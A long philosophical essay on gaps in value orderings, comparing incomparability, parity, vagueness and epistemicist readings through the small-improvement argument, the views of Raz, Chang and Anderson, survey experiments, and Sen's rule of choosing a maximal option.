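# Incomparability, parity and vagueness: three readings of the gaps in human value orderings, and whether an AI may fill them

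## What is a gap in a value ordering, and what would it be to fill one?

In value theory, a value ordering ranks options by how good they are in some stated respect, such as jobs by how good they are as careers or paintings by their beauty. Many of these orderings seem to have gaps. Of two very different careers, neither may seem better, yet they do not seem equally good either, because a slightly higher salary in one would not make it the better career. In the standard example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose during the Second World War between staying in France with his mother, who badly needed him, and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. It is hard to see what further facts about the two options would have settled the matter for him.

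### Better, equally good, or neither

Philosophers usually start from a single relation, "at least as good as", and define the other relations in an ordering from it. A is better than B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. A and B are equally good when each is at least as good as the other.

Most philosophers take "at least as good as" to be transitive: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. It follows that if two options are equally good, anything even slightly better than one is also better than the other. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A-plus is better than A. Then A-plus is at least as good as A, which is at least as good as B, so A-plus is at least as good as B. But B is not at least as good as A-plus. If it were, A would be too, since A is at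 least as good as B, and that contradicts A-plus being better than A. So A-plus is better than B.

An ordering is complete if, for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equally good. A transitive ordering need not be complete. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive, but in most pairs of people, neither is an ancestor of the other. Lengths do form a complete ordering. Henrik Andersson and Anders Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that of any two things that have a length, one is longer or they are equally long, and that the same goes for weight and age. Philosophers disagree about whether goodness is like length in this respect, and some think it must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports an argument that completeness is a matter of logic for every comparative, so that of any two things, one must be at least as tall, as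 red or as good as the other.

Here, a "gap" is any pair of options where neither seems better and the two do not seem equally good, whatever the explanation. The word "seems" is needed because, on one explanation, the ordering is complete and people do not know how it ranks the two options.

### Better in what respect?

One thing can be better than another only in some respect. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* points out that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in mass, length or some other respect. "Better than" likewise relates two things with respect to a third, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Once we name it, even proverbially hopeless comparisons become easy. Cheese tastes better than chalk, and apples are worse than oranges for preventing scurvy.

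A covering consideration can be broad. "Goodness as a career" includes salary, how interesting the work is, how well one gets on with people in the field and how much time is left for family life. According to *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002), a covering consideration may be nothing more than a list of the things that matter, so the lack of a single value combining them does not by itself create a gap. The covering consideration keeps that list fixed from one comparison to the next. Otherwise, someone who ranks banking first for pay and design first for independence might seem to reveal a gap, when they have only answered two different questions.

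Not everyone accepts that the respect has to be substantive. According to Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, James Griffin, David Wiggins, Raz and others allow comparisons with respect to bare "value" or "goodness", so that human life could rank above delicious dessert. She replies with the case of an emergency-room doctor who could efficiently save lives for 20 hours a day, but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Chang argues that the doctor has not mismeasured the value of life, because what matters in her situation is a balance of values. The example shows that an abstract ranking of values is a poor guide to particular choices. It less clearly refutes Griffin and the others, who could say that the ranking holds and that other things also bear on how the doctor should live. The dispute makes little difference to comparing two careers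 as careers, since both sides can agree on the respect in question.

The covering consideration also distinguishes comparisons that fail from comparisons that do not apply. It is absurd to ask whether the number four or the colour blue is tastier, and such pairs are usually called "noncomparable". Chang explains the absurdity by the range of things to which a term properly applies. A lamp is within the range of "tasty" because it is the sort of thing that could be tasty, though it happens not to be. A number is outside the range, so a comparison of its taste with anything else's can neither succeed nor fail. Two things that are noncomparable in one respect may still be comparable in another. Rotten eggs and the number nine are noncomparable in taste, but the number is perhaps more pleasant to think about.

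Two things are incomparable, by contrast, when the covering consideration applies to both but no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, whereas "not better than" describes only how they do not. Incomparability is a serious matter for anyone who has to choose, but noncomparability is not, because nobody faces a real choice between a number and a colour as things to eat. Noncomparable pairs are not gaps in the sense that matters, because at least one member was never among the options that the ordering ranks.

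### A confused vocabulary

Writers on this subject use the same words in several senses. "Incommensurable" goes back to Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side, and concluded that the two lengths had no common measure. (They do have one, on the scale of real numbers, so the original example was not a true instance.) Chang counts six modern uses of the word in ethics and value theory alone. Isaiah Berlin, for instance, applied it to values that people cannot fully realise together, such as knowledge and happiness, which is different from being unable to rank two options. Thomas Kuhn used it in yet another sense, for scientific theories with different basic concepts.

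Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, applying both to two options when neither is better and they are not equal in value. Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, proposed distinguishing the two words. In her usage, two things are incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale has units, like a thermometer or a yardstick, and so shows how far apart two things are, while an ordinal ranking gives only their order. Incommensurable things may still be comparable. For example, no single unit measures both the value of buying a new car and the value of giving the money to Oxfam, but the gift may still be morally better. If two things stand in no comparative relation at all, however, they also have no shared unit.

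Chang also objected to Raz's definition of "incomparable" as "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good" because it rules out by definition any other way for two things to be comparable, and that ought to be open to argument. Her own definition has changed. In 1997, she counted two things as incomparable if it was not true that any positive relation held between them, which included vague cases. In her later handbook chapter, it must be false that any holds, which excludes them. The later definition is more useful because it lets one ask whether a gap is a case of incomparability or of vagueness.

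John Broome prefers the word "incommensurate". In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, he applies it to two things when neither is definitely better than the other and they are not definitely equally good. The word "definitely" leaves room for vagueness, and Broome believes that all such cases are simply cases of vagueness. Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurability" as an umbrella term for every explanation, though they admit that Chang's usage is the etymologically correct one. So a philosopher who writes that two careers are incommensurable may be making the strong claim that no value relation holds between them (Raz), the weaker claim that they share no common unit of value (Chang), or little more than the observation that they are hard to compare.

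### Two careers and a bonus

A slightly adapted example from Chang's chapter in the same volume shows what a gap is and what it would take to fill one. A person is choosing between a career in interior design (D) and one in investment banking (B). The covering consideration is goodness as a career. Banking is better in some relevant respects and design in others, and overall neither seems at least as good as the other. Chang calls such a comparison a hard case. She thinks the clearest hard cases involve options that, like these two, differ in quality and not merely in amount.

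Now add a third option, a banking career exactly like the first except that it comes without the year-end bonus (B-minus). B is better than B-minus, since the two differ only in the bonus and a bonus counts in a career's favour. But the loss of the bonus does not seem to tip the balance towards design. D stands in a gap with B-minus just as it does with B. (The main argument for the existence of gaps relies on small differences of exactly this sort.)

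Three options make three pairs, and the ordering ranks only one of them, placing B above B-minus. A completion of the ordering is a complete ordering that keeps this ranking and adds the two that are missing. D could be better than, worse than or equal to each of B and B-minus, which gives nine combinations. Transitivity rules out four of these, leaving five completions. If D is better than or equal to B, it must also be better than B-minus, because B is better than B-minus. If D is worse than B, any of the three relations to B-minus is still possible.

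| Place of D | Resulting order, best first | What the completion adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | D, then B, then B-minus | Design is better than banking, with or without the bonus |
| Tied with B | D and B together, then B-minus | Design is exactly as good as banking with the bonus |
| Between | B, then D, then B-minus | Banking is better with the bonus and worse without it |
| Tied with B-minus | B, then D and B-minus together | Design is exactly as good as banking without the bonus |
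| Last | B, then B-minus, then D | Banking is better than design, with or without the bonus |

Leaving ties aside, there are three strict completions: D first, D between B and B-minus, and D last. Every entry in the right-hand column is a substantive claim about careers, and none of them follows from B being better than B-minus. Putting D between the two banking jobs implies that a single bonus is enough to turn a career that is worse than design into one that is better. A tie is an even stronger claim, because it equates design with one particular pay package so exactly that any improvement to either career, however small, would make that career the better one.

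People often complete an ordering without noticing. Suppose a careers adviser scores the options out of ten and gives B an 8, B-minus a 7 and D a 7.5, which places D between the other two. She may have weighted pay, interest and free time and added up the results, and other weights could have put her in another row of the table. But any score for D would have placed it somewhere, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. This is why Andersson and Herlitz hold that, if some options really are neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good, ordinary numbers cannot accurately represent their value.

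There is still a reason to want a completion. Under standard theories of rational choice, people should take an option that is at least as good as every alternative, and none of D, B and B-minus seems to meet that test. B is better than B-minus, so a sensible person will not take the banking job without the bonus when the same job is available with it, but the ordering does not settle the choice between B and D. In every row of the table, at least one option meets the test. In the last three rows, B is the best of the three jobs, so the choice differs between those rows only if the bank withdraws the bonus. The chooser should then take the design job if D is between B and B-minus, the banking job if D is last, and either if D is tied with B-minus.

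What the gap is determines whether a person who picks a row is discovering something, deciding something or making a mistake. Raz and other incomparabilists hold that no positive value relation holds between D and B as careers. Chang holds that the two are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, distinct from better, worse and equally good. Broome holds that it is vague which career is better, much as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On a fourth view, which Chang calls epistemicism and the philosopher Donald Regan has defended, one career is better or the two are equally good, so one row of the table is already true, but we do not know which.

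## Does the small-improvement argument show that such gaps exist?

The main argument that gaps exist is what Chang named the small-improvement argument. If two options are equally good, slightly improving one makes it better than the other. But in many cases where neither option seems better, the improved one still does not seem better than the other, so the original two do not seem to have been equally good.

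For any options A and B, and an improved version of A called A-plus, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than B.
4. If A and B are equally good, then anything better than A is also better than B.
5. Therefore, A and B are not equally good.
6. Therefore, A is not better than B, B is not better than A, and the two are not equally good.

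Lines 1 to 3 describe a particular case. Line 4 is the general principle derived earlier from the transitivity of "at least as good as". If A and B were equally good, then A-plus, which is better than A, would also be better than B by line 4. That contradicts line 3, so A and B are not equally good, which is line 5. Line 6 combines lines 1 and 5.

In the example of the two careers, A is the banking job without the year-end bonus, A-plus is the same job with the bonus, and B is the career in interior design. The argument requires only two judgements, that design is not better than banking without the bonus and that banking with the bonus is not better than design. The other half of line 1 then follows, because if banking without the bonus were better than design, banking with the bonus would be too. Anyone who thinks the ordering of the three careers is complete must reject at least one of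 the two judgements. Four of the five completions in the table above conflict with exactly one of them, and the one that puts design between the two banking jobs conflicts with both.

The argument works equally well with a small loss, since one can start from the job with the bonus and take the bonus away. In *Small Amendment Arguments* (2025), Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens treat the small-improvement argument as one of three arguments that change an option slightly and reach the same conclusion. They also derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments show that an ordering is incomplete.

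### From preferences to values

The argument began in decision theory, as a point about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Savage's idea was to slightly improve one of two options between which a person seems indifferent. If she really is indifferent, she should then prefer the improved option. If she does not, her original lack of preference was not indifference.

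Ronald de Sousa gave a version of the argument in 1974, quoted in Thomas Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023). Someone tries to buy a woman's virtue. She seems indifferent between keeping it and having $1,000, and she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. The standard axioms of preference imply that she must prefer $1,500 to her virtue by the same margin. She does not, and de Sousa preferred to call her virtue and the money incomparable.

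In the 1980s, several philosophers applied the argument to value itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The Novelist is neither better nor worse than the First Poet, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Parfit thought it need not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the argument in 1985 in work on moral dilemmas, and Raz used it in 1986 to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist.

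The later versions of the argument are about how good the careers or the poets are, regardless of what anyone prefers. This change from preferences to value matters. A person may have incomplete preferences because she has not made up her mind, and we would learn nothing about the options from that.

Raz also turned the argument into a test. As Andersson and Herlitz report, he held that two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. He called this the "mark of incommensurability" and described it as a failure of transitivity. That description can be confusing, because the argument assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive. The relation that fails to be transitive is "neither better nor worse than". Banking with the bonus is neither better nor worse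 than design, and design is neither better nor worse than banking without the bonus, but banking with the bonus is better than banking without it. "Equally good" is transitive, so in such a case "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good".

De Sousa and Raz concluded that the options were incomparable, while Parfit concluded that they were only roughly comparable. Both conclusions go beyond line 6, which mentions only the three standard relations. Incomparability follows only if we also assume that no other positive relation exists, and Chang rejects that assumption.

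### Giving up transitivity instead

Few people would deny that a job is better with a bonus than without one. The other premises, including the general principle in line 4, are easier to challenge.

Raleigh objects that the same judgements about the case can be used to reject transitivity instead of completeness. If the ordering is complete and neither A nor B is better, they must be equally good. But A-plus is better than A and not better than B, so transitivity fails: something can be better than one of two equally good options without being better than the other. The judgements, transitivity and completeness cannot all be true, and we cannot tell from the case alone which to give up. Completeness and transitivity are both standard axioms of rational choice theory. According to Raleigh, the argument therefore cannot persuade anyone to abandon completeness unless they already have independent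 reasons for preferring transitivity, and philosophers who use the argument have rarely offered any.

Some have tried to avoid the problem by leaving transitivity out. *Hard cases of comparison* (Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter, 2016) assumes that A and B are equal, substitutes one for the other in line 3 and derives a contradiction. A later paper by Messerli and Reuter adds that first-order logic is enough for this. But logic permits substitution only when A and B are the same thing, and two different careers can be equally good. The principle that equally good things are interchangeable in comparisons is a substantial claim about value and, as Raleigh points out, implies line 4.

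He is right that the argument depends on transitivity. But anyone who gives up transitivity to save completeness has to say that design is exactly as good as banking with the bonus and exactly as good as banking without it, although the bonus makes banking better. No assignment of numbers could represent that, since design would need two different scores. "Equally good" would then mean little more than "neither is better", and someone who wanted a complete ranking of careers would still not have one. So even those who accept the reversed argument have to admit that the two careers lack the property that makes ties useful, which is that either option can replace the other in any further comparison.

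### Might we simply not know which is better?

A more natural response is Regan's view that the ordering is complete but we do not know how it ranks the two careers. According to Raleigh, Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all the judgements the argument requires, and should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. In 1997, Regan described comparability as his working hypothesis and warned that nothing in this area is obvious.

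Ignorance can produce the same pattern as a gap. Suppose two hikers cannot tell which of two distant peaks is higher. If someone adds a metre of stones to one of them, the hikers know that peak is now higher than before, but they still cannot tell which of the two is higher. Nobody would infer from this that heights form an incomplete ordering. The hikers are entitled to say "we do not know whether the first peak is higher", but not "the first peak is not higher". If our judgements about careers are like this, lines 1 and 3 are unjustified, even if the small improvement clearly fails to settle which career is better.

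The argument's defender therefore has to find cases where it is reasonable to believe "not better". Careers are poor examples because they depend so much on an unknown future. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang asks whether a cup of coffee or a cup of jasmine tea tastes better to the person drinking them. The drinker has tasted both and may judge that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to say what further information she could be missing.

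This is a good answer to the simplest form of the ignorance view, on which more facts would reveal the ranking. It is not conclusive, because people can misjudge small differences in their own enjoyment. But anyone who relies on that possibility has to suppose that there is a fact about exactly how the two tastes compare, even though the person tasting them cannot detect it. This supposition needs its own argument, and some philosophers have tried to draw one from the theory of vagueness.

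Gustafsson and Espinoza raise a different objection in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument* (2010). They accept that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but argue that these reasons conflict and so do not support believing all the premises at once. Similarly, two witnesses may each be believable alone, but if each gives grounds for doubting the other, we should not accept a story that relies on both.

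Erik Carlson replied, in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict. There is room to do this, since the argument does not need all of line 1. If Carlson's repair works, Gustafsson and Espinoza have found a fault in the usual statement of the argument, not in the idea behind it. Their objection is also about what a rational agent must prefer, so it affects claims about value only to the extent that rationally required preferences match how good things are.

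### What if "better" is vague?

Lines 1 and 3 also assume a definite answer to whether one option is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy, which can arise because "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as" are vague. Justin Klocksiem made a similar objection in 2010 to defend what Chang calls the trichotomy thesis, that two things can compare only by the three standard relations. Gustafsson also made a similar objection in 2013. On their view, one of the three relations may hold between the two careers, but it may be indeterminate which.

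The objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "not". If it is indeterminate whether banking with the bonus is better than design, then the claim that it is better is neither true nor false. Whether line 3 holds depends on whether it means that this claim is not true or that it is false. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, compare the two formulations. On supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, a premise of the form "it is not true that A-plus is better than B" holds in a borderline case, but the plain premise "A-plus is not better than B" is neither true nor false, so an argument that depends on the plain premise fails.

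Espinoza's objection limits what the argument can prove, but the weaker formulation still shows that neither "one career is better" nor "the careers are equally good" is true. This is enough for a gap in the neutral sense, but not for incomparability in Chang's later sense, which requires each of the relations to be false, not merely not true.

Flanigan and Halstead prefer a different theory of vagueness, epistemicism, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. For example, a man stops being bald at some exact number of hairs, but neither counting hairs nor thinking about the word "bald" will reveal that number. Applied to comparisons, epistemicism gives a stronger version of the ignorance view, on which even a person who knows all the ordinary facts cannot know the ranking.

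Their example compares the creativity of a painter, Francis, with that of a musician, Kate. Neither seems more creative, and making one of Francis's frescoes slightly more creative would not seem to put him ahead. If epistemicism is true and this is a borderline case, then one of them is more creative or they are exactly equal. Suppose Francis is slightly behind. Some small improvement would make him exactly as creative as Kate, and a further one would put him ahead, but nobody could know when either had happened. So at least one of the negative judgements in the argument must be false. On this account, incomparabilists conclude that there is no ranking when we just don't know what it is.

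Flanigan and Halstead's conclusion assumes that hard cases are borderline cases of vague comparatives and that epistemicism is the right theory of vagueness, and they defend neither assumption in the paper. They also have an argument that does not require hard cases to be vague. Suppose there is a sharp threshold for being creative, and that Elton is just above it and Freddie just below. A creative person is more creative than one who is not, so Elton is more creative than Freddie. But if the two are creative in different ways, the comparison will look like any other hard case. One side would then be ahead in some hard cases, which is a problem for Chang as well as Raz.

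This second argument relies on the principle that anything that has a quality has more of it than anything that lacks it. The principle is plausible for creativity but less certain for goodness. Flanigan and Halstead acknowledge Gustafsson's theory that some lives are "blank", meaning not good, bad or neutral, and that a good life need not be better than a blank one. They regard the theory as highly controversial and add that it would not undermine the principle for things other than lives.

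Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, goes further and argues that for any two good things, one is better or they are equally good. One of his reasons is that epistemicists have less to explain. In a series of banking careers that differ only in salary, running from clearly worse than a design career to clearly better, an epistemicist has to explain only the point where banking overtakes design. Anyone who believes in a zone where neither is better has to explain two points, the zone's start and its end. His other reason is that only epistemicism adequately explains which pairs of goods appear to be incommensurable and which do not.

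Epistemicism has only one boundary, which is an advantage at least over views on which the zone has sharp edges. But that boundary is hard to accept, because it means that some exact salary makes banking precisely as good as design and a penny more makes it better. With "bald", one can say that the way people use the word somehow fixes the boundary. Forrester cannot easily say the same about careers, because he argues against his opponents that a change in how people use "better" could not make one career better than another. If usage does not fix the exact salary, something about the value of the careers must, and it is unclear what that could be.

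Epistemicism could still explain why small improvements fail to settle hard comparisons. An epistemicist can accept all of the argument's claims about how such cases seem to us and deny only that lines 1 and 3 are both true.

### Do ordinary people make these judgements?

Most of this debate relies on philosophers' own reactions to examples. Messerli and Reuter tested whether other people share those reactions. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked 99 participants to imagine choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and another 97 to imagine choosing between careers at two law firms, which the researchers expected people to regard as equally good.

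Each participant answered three questions. The first was whether one option was better than the other, worse, or neither. The second repeated this comparison with two extra holidays added to one legal career. The third compared that legal career with and without the extra holidays. These questions correspond to lines 1, 3 and 2 of the argument.

Of the 99 people who compared law with art, 42 chose "neither better nor worse" and the rest ranked one above the other. After the extra holidays were added, 33 of those 42 gave the same answer and nine now preferred law. The holidays made a much greater difference with the two law firms, where 78 of the 92 people who had chosen "neither" now preferred the firm that offered them. This is roughly what one would expect if people treat the two law firms as equals but not the two careers. A second study, which used one dollar as the improvement, found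 a similar contrast between 105 participants who compared going out with friends with doing sports and 104 who compared two fitness clubs.

The third question produced a less clear result. Of the 33 people who had twice answered "neither" about law and art, 20 said that the legal career with extra holidays was better than the one without. The other 13 did not, so they did not accept all the argument's premises.

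A follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli, 2017), tested whether the importance of the decision makes a difference. Reuter and Messerli asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study, neither of which they could say was better, and then offered a 5% discount on one of them. In another study, 161 people named two countries and imagined living in one of them for either one year or 25 years, with an extra dollar a week as the improvement. The table gives the results for the hard comparisons in both papers.

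| Source | Choice | Small improvement | Still "neither" after the improvement | Of these, said the improved option was better than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messerli and Reuter | Lawyer or artist | Two additional holidays | 33 of 42 (79%) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
| Messerli and Reuter | Friends or sports | One dollar | 60% | 71% |
| Reuter and Messerli | Two drinks | 5% discount | 38% | 6 of 21 (29%) |
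| Reuter and Messerli | Two events | 5% discount | 37% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Reuter and Messerli | Two courses of study | 5% discount | 51% | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Reuter and Messerli | A country for one year | One dollar a week | 39 of 83 (47%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Reuter and Messerli | A country for 25 years | One dollar a week | 42 of 78 (54%) | 22 of 42 (52%) |

Only the people in the last column accepted all the judgements the argument requires. Someone who answers "neither better nor worse" to all three questions may think that all three options are equally good and that a discount on a drink is too small to count. Those answers fit a complete ordering. They were the most common response for drinks, events and a year abroad, and less common for decisions with larger consequences, although the difference between one year and 25 years was only marginally significant.

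The order of the questions also had a strong effect. When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price, between 85% and 91% said yes. People readily accept line 2 when they consider it alone. But after saying that a discount does not settle a harder comparison, many people no longer treat it as an improvement.

Messerli and Reuter's data cannot refute Regan's position, though they say the data seem to. Participants could answer "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse", but not "I don't know", so people who were merely unsure had no better option than "neither". Messerli and Reuter reply that most people know well enough what an evening with friends or a session of sports is like, and that if people were only unsure of their preferences, the incentive should have helped them decide. Familiar options do make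 ignorance of ordinary facts a less likely explanation. But the incentive would help only if it were larger than the uncertainty, and in the hikers' case the metre of stones was not.

The two researchers also tested whether people treat the options in a hard case as incomparable. Of 155 participants, 71 said that a career as a lawyer was neither better nor worse than one as an architect. These 71 then said how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the careers (about nine on average) and how important holidays were to them. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, only the appeal of the holidays could persuade anyone, so people who cared more about holidays should need fewer of them. They found almost no correlation between the two answers (r = −0.07) and concluded that people treat the careers as roughly comparable.

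This conclusion is doubtful. Even if two careers are only roughly comparable, someone who cares a great deal about holidays should need fewer days off to make one clearly better. Both views therefore predict this correlation, so its absence doesn't favor either. The result also comes from one pair of careers and a fairly small sample, and the researchers accept that other hard cases may involve true incomparability.

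Reuter and Messerli also tested the philosopher Peter Schaber's claim that people are happy to toss a coin between equally good options but consider it inappropriate in a hard case. They found no significant difference among 146 participants. For courses of study, 15 of the 29 people facing a hard case approved of a coin toss, compared with 14 of the 25 for whom the discount had settled the matter. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. Tossing a coin to choose a country was acceptable to 62 of 83 people when the choice was for one year, but to only 39 of 78 when it was for 25 years. These results are evidence against Schaber's claim about what people think, but a survey cannot refute Chang's claim that people should not use a coin in hard cases.

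Experiments like these can show how widely people make the judgements in lines 1 to 3, and in which kinds of choice, but not whether the judgements are true. They also do not favour one reading of the gaps over another, because every reading predicts the same answers. If the two careers are incomparable or on a par, they may well remain so after two extra holidays are added to one. If it is vague which is better, it may still be vague, and if people do not know which is better, they may still not know. The argument has the same limit. It gives good reason to think that options in a gap do not behave as equals, since a small improvement would break a tie but does not settle these comparisons. It does not show which reading explains this.

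## Could the two options simply be incomparable?

On the most direct reading of a gap, banking and design have no ranking as careers because no positive value relation holds between them. But Chang notes that two careers that are incomparable in terms of a person's well-being may still be comparable in terms of financial security.

Raz is the best-known defender of this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that some comparisons are merely indeterminate, because language in general is indeterminate, but he thought that real incomparability was common. Incomparability is also central to his theory of human agency. *Incommensurability and Agency* (1997) contrasts a rationalist picture of action, in which people typically do what they think they have the strongest reason to do, with a classical picture, in which their reasons often leave several options open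 and they choose among those.

Raz's case for the classical picture starts from what he called the "basic belief", that most of the time people have several options, any of which they could reasonably choose or reject. On a free evening, someone might read, phone a friend or go for a walk. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, reconstructs the rest of the argument. If there were most reason to go for a walk, the person should do that, and the other options would not be open. Exact ties also leave options open, but they are too rare to explain so much freedom, so incomparability must explain it.

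This argument works only if nothing else could explain the freedom. Chang objects that the argument assumes there are just three ways for options to compare, and that people who reject Raz's theory, herself included, can accept the basic belief too. The basic belief is good evidence that gaps are common, but not that the options in them are incomparable.

### Refusing to sell a friend

Raz had another argument, about a special class of goods. Suppose someone offers a man a large sum of money to leave his wife for a month. Most people would refuse, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thought such reactions are part of what it is to have this kind of relationship. Social conventions determine what marriage and friendship are, and someone open to such offers has a different kind of relationship.

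Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, examines the argument through the case of a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end a friendship. "Money" here stands for the ordinary things it buys, such as cars and cruises. If the million would pay for her mother's life-saving operation, the choice would really be between a friendship and a life.

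As Chang reconstructs it, Raz's argument works by elimination. Refusing the money expresses a high regard for the friendship, so the refusal must rest on some belief about how the two compare. Believing that the friendship is worse than the money, or exactly as good, would not express any special regard for it. People who believed the friendship was better would gladly pay money to acquire a friend, but those who refuse the money refuse that exchange too. The only belief left is that friendship and money are incomparable. Raz concluded that only people who believe this are capable of having friends.

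He knew that people often lose friends by moving far away for a better-paid job. In his view, this does not show the same lack of respect as taking cash to stop seeing someone, because work and companionship are both parts of a life and each person may balance the two.

Chang doubts that friendship requires believing that friendship and money are incomparable. Someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend. Most people have never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. If a philosopher persuaded one of them that they are, it would not follow that none of her past friendships had been real.

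She also points out that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is equally incomparable with friendship, so the belief cannot express a higher regard for one than for the other. People do call a great pianist's performance "incomparable", but they mean that it is far better than the rest. Believing that friendship is incomparable with money in that sense does express high regard for friendship, but it ranks friendship far above money, so the two must be comparable.

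A ranking can also explain the refusals. A person might think it best not to exchange friendship and money at all, second best to have the friendship, and third best to have the money. She would then refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one. Raz admitted that such a ranking fits what people do, but denied that it represents how they value things. If they thought friendship better, they would have to regard anyone who gave it up for money as acting against reason. Most of us, he thought, regard such a person's life as poorer in some ways and richer in others, much like the life of someone who neglects music to pursue another goal.

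That is Raz's best reply, but it depends on a doubtful claim about what most people think. Chang describes someone who has the necessities of life but no friends or luxuries, and has an equal chance of acquiring either. Choosing the luxuries would seem to be a mistake, not just a different taste. She adds that people may be unwilling to buy friends only because they know it is impossible. If God offered a lonely rich man a real friendship, with a shared history, in exchange for his yacht, the man should take it.

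Chang's own explanation is that friendship is often "emphatically" better than money. One thing is emphatically better than another if it is better and would stay better no matter how much of the other good were added. A close friendship may be emphatically better than a million dollars, but a stiff acquaintance with the local butcher, also a friendship of sorts, may be worse than a million dollars. This explains the indignation in the first case without implying that every friendship is better than any sum of money.

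Even if Raz's argument succeeds, friendship and money may be incomparable for some people and comparable for others. He held that people who care more about money than about friends are not mistaken, only incapable of having friends, so no neutral standpoint settles whether the two are comparable. The argument would also explain few of the gaps that trouble people who have to choose. Nobody is indignant when asked to compare a career in banking with one in design, and comparing them does not disqualify anyone from either.

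### Anderson's three conditions

Elizabeth Anderson's account covers ordinary hard cases more directly. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), which Andersson and Herlitz quote, she holds that two goods are incomparable when three conditions are met:

1. They meet the relevant standard in very different ways.
2. Neither is a much better example of its own way of meeting the standard than the other is of its way.
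3. Neither way of meeting the standard is categorically superior to the other.

The two careers seem to meet these conditions. Banking and design are good careers for different reasons, each is a decent example of its kind, and neither kind is better in itself. The second condition also explains why some very different things are easy to compare. A brilliant career in design is better than a wretched one in banking because it is a far better example of its kind.

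But philosophers who think the careers are on a par, or that it is vague which is better, could agree that the same three conditions describe when gaps occur. To show that these are cases of incomparability, Anderson needs her theory of value. She holds that for something to be good is roughly for it to be rational to value it, and that a comparison of two goods must serve some practical purpose. If there is no good reason to compare their overall value, no such comparison is true and the goods are incomparable.

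Anderson describes three ways we can lack good reasons to compare options. First, the comparison may be silly or boring, like ranking every work of art in the world. Chang replies that even odd comparisons can matter to someone, such as the judge of a youth art contest who has to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti.

Second, it may be sensible to choose on a whim, as when deciding how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. Chang answers that even if we may choose a dessert on a whim, we can still have reasons to compare the desserts, for example on nutrition.

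Anderson's third suggestion is more important. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman values her mother and her friend in different ways, not just to different degrees, so she should ask what she owes to each rather than choose by ranking the two options on a common scale.

This is a plausible description of how a decent person would think. Chang replies that two goods can be compared without a common unit, like the new car and the gift to Oxfam, and that comparing them does not commit anyone to maximising a quantity. So the woman may be right not to measure her mother against her friend, and saving her mother may still be better.

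Even if Anderson's argument succeeds, it may not establish strict incomparability. On her theory, a pointless comparison has no truth value, so the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that her view is better described as one of indeterminacy.

### Choosing when no option is best

The usual rule is to choose an "optimal" option, meaning one at least as good as every alternative. When options are incomparable, as with the three careers earlier, there may be no such option. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of an apple, a pear and an orange. The pear is better than the orange, and the apple is incomparable with both. The orange is not optimal, because the pear is better. The pear and the apple are not optimal either, because neither is at least as good as the other. If rationality requires an optimal choice, none of the three fruits can be chosen rationally.

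In 1997, the economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, to choose a maximal option. An option is maximal if no available alternative is better. The apple and the pear are maximal and the orange is not, so a rational person may take the apple or the pear. In the career example, design and banking with the bonus are maximal, and banking without the bonus is not.

A finite set of options always has at least one maximal member, provided that "better than" is transitive. If we start with any option and keep moving to a better one, transitivity ensures that we never return to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. If the ordering is complete, a maximal option is also optimal, because an option that is not worse than another must be better or equally good. Sen's rule therefore gives the same answer as the usual rule wherever the usual rule works, and still gives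 an answer where the ordering has gaps.

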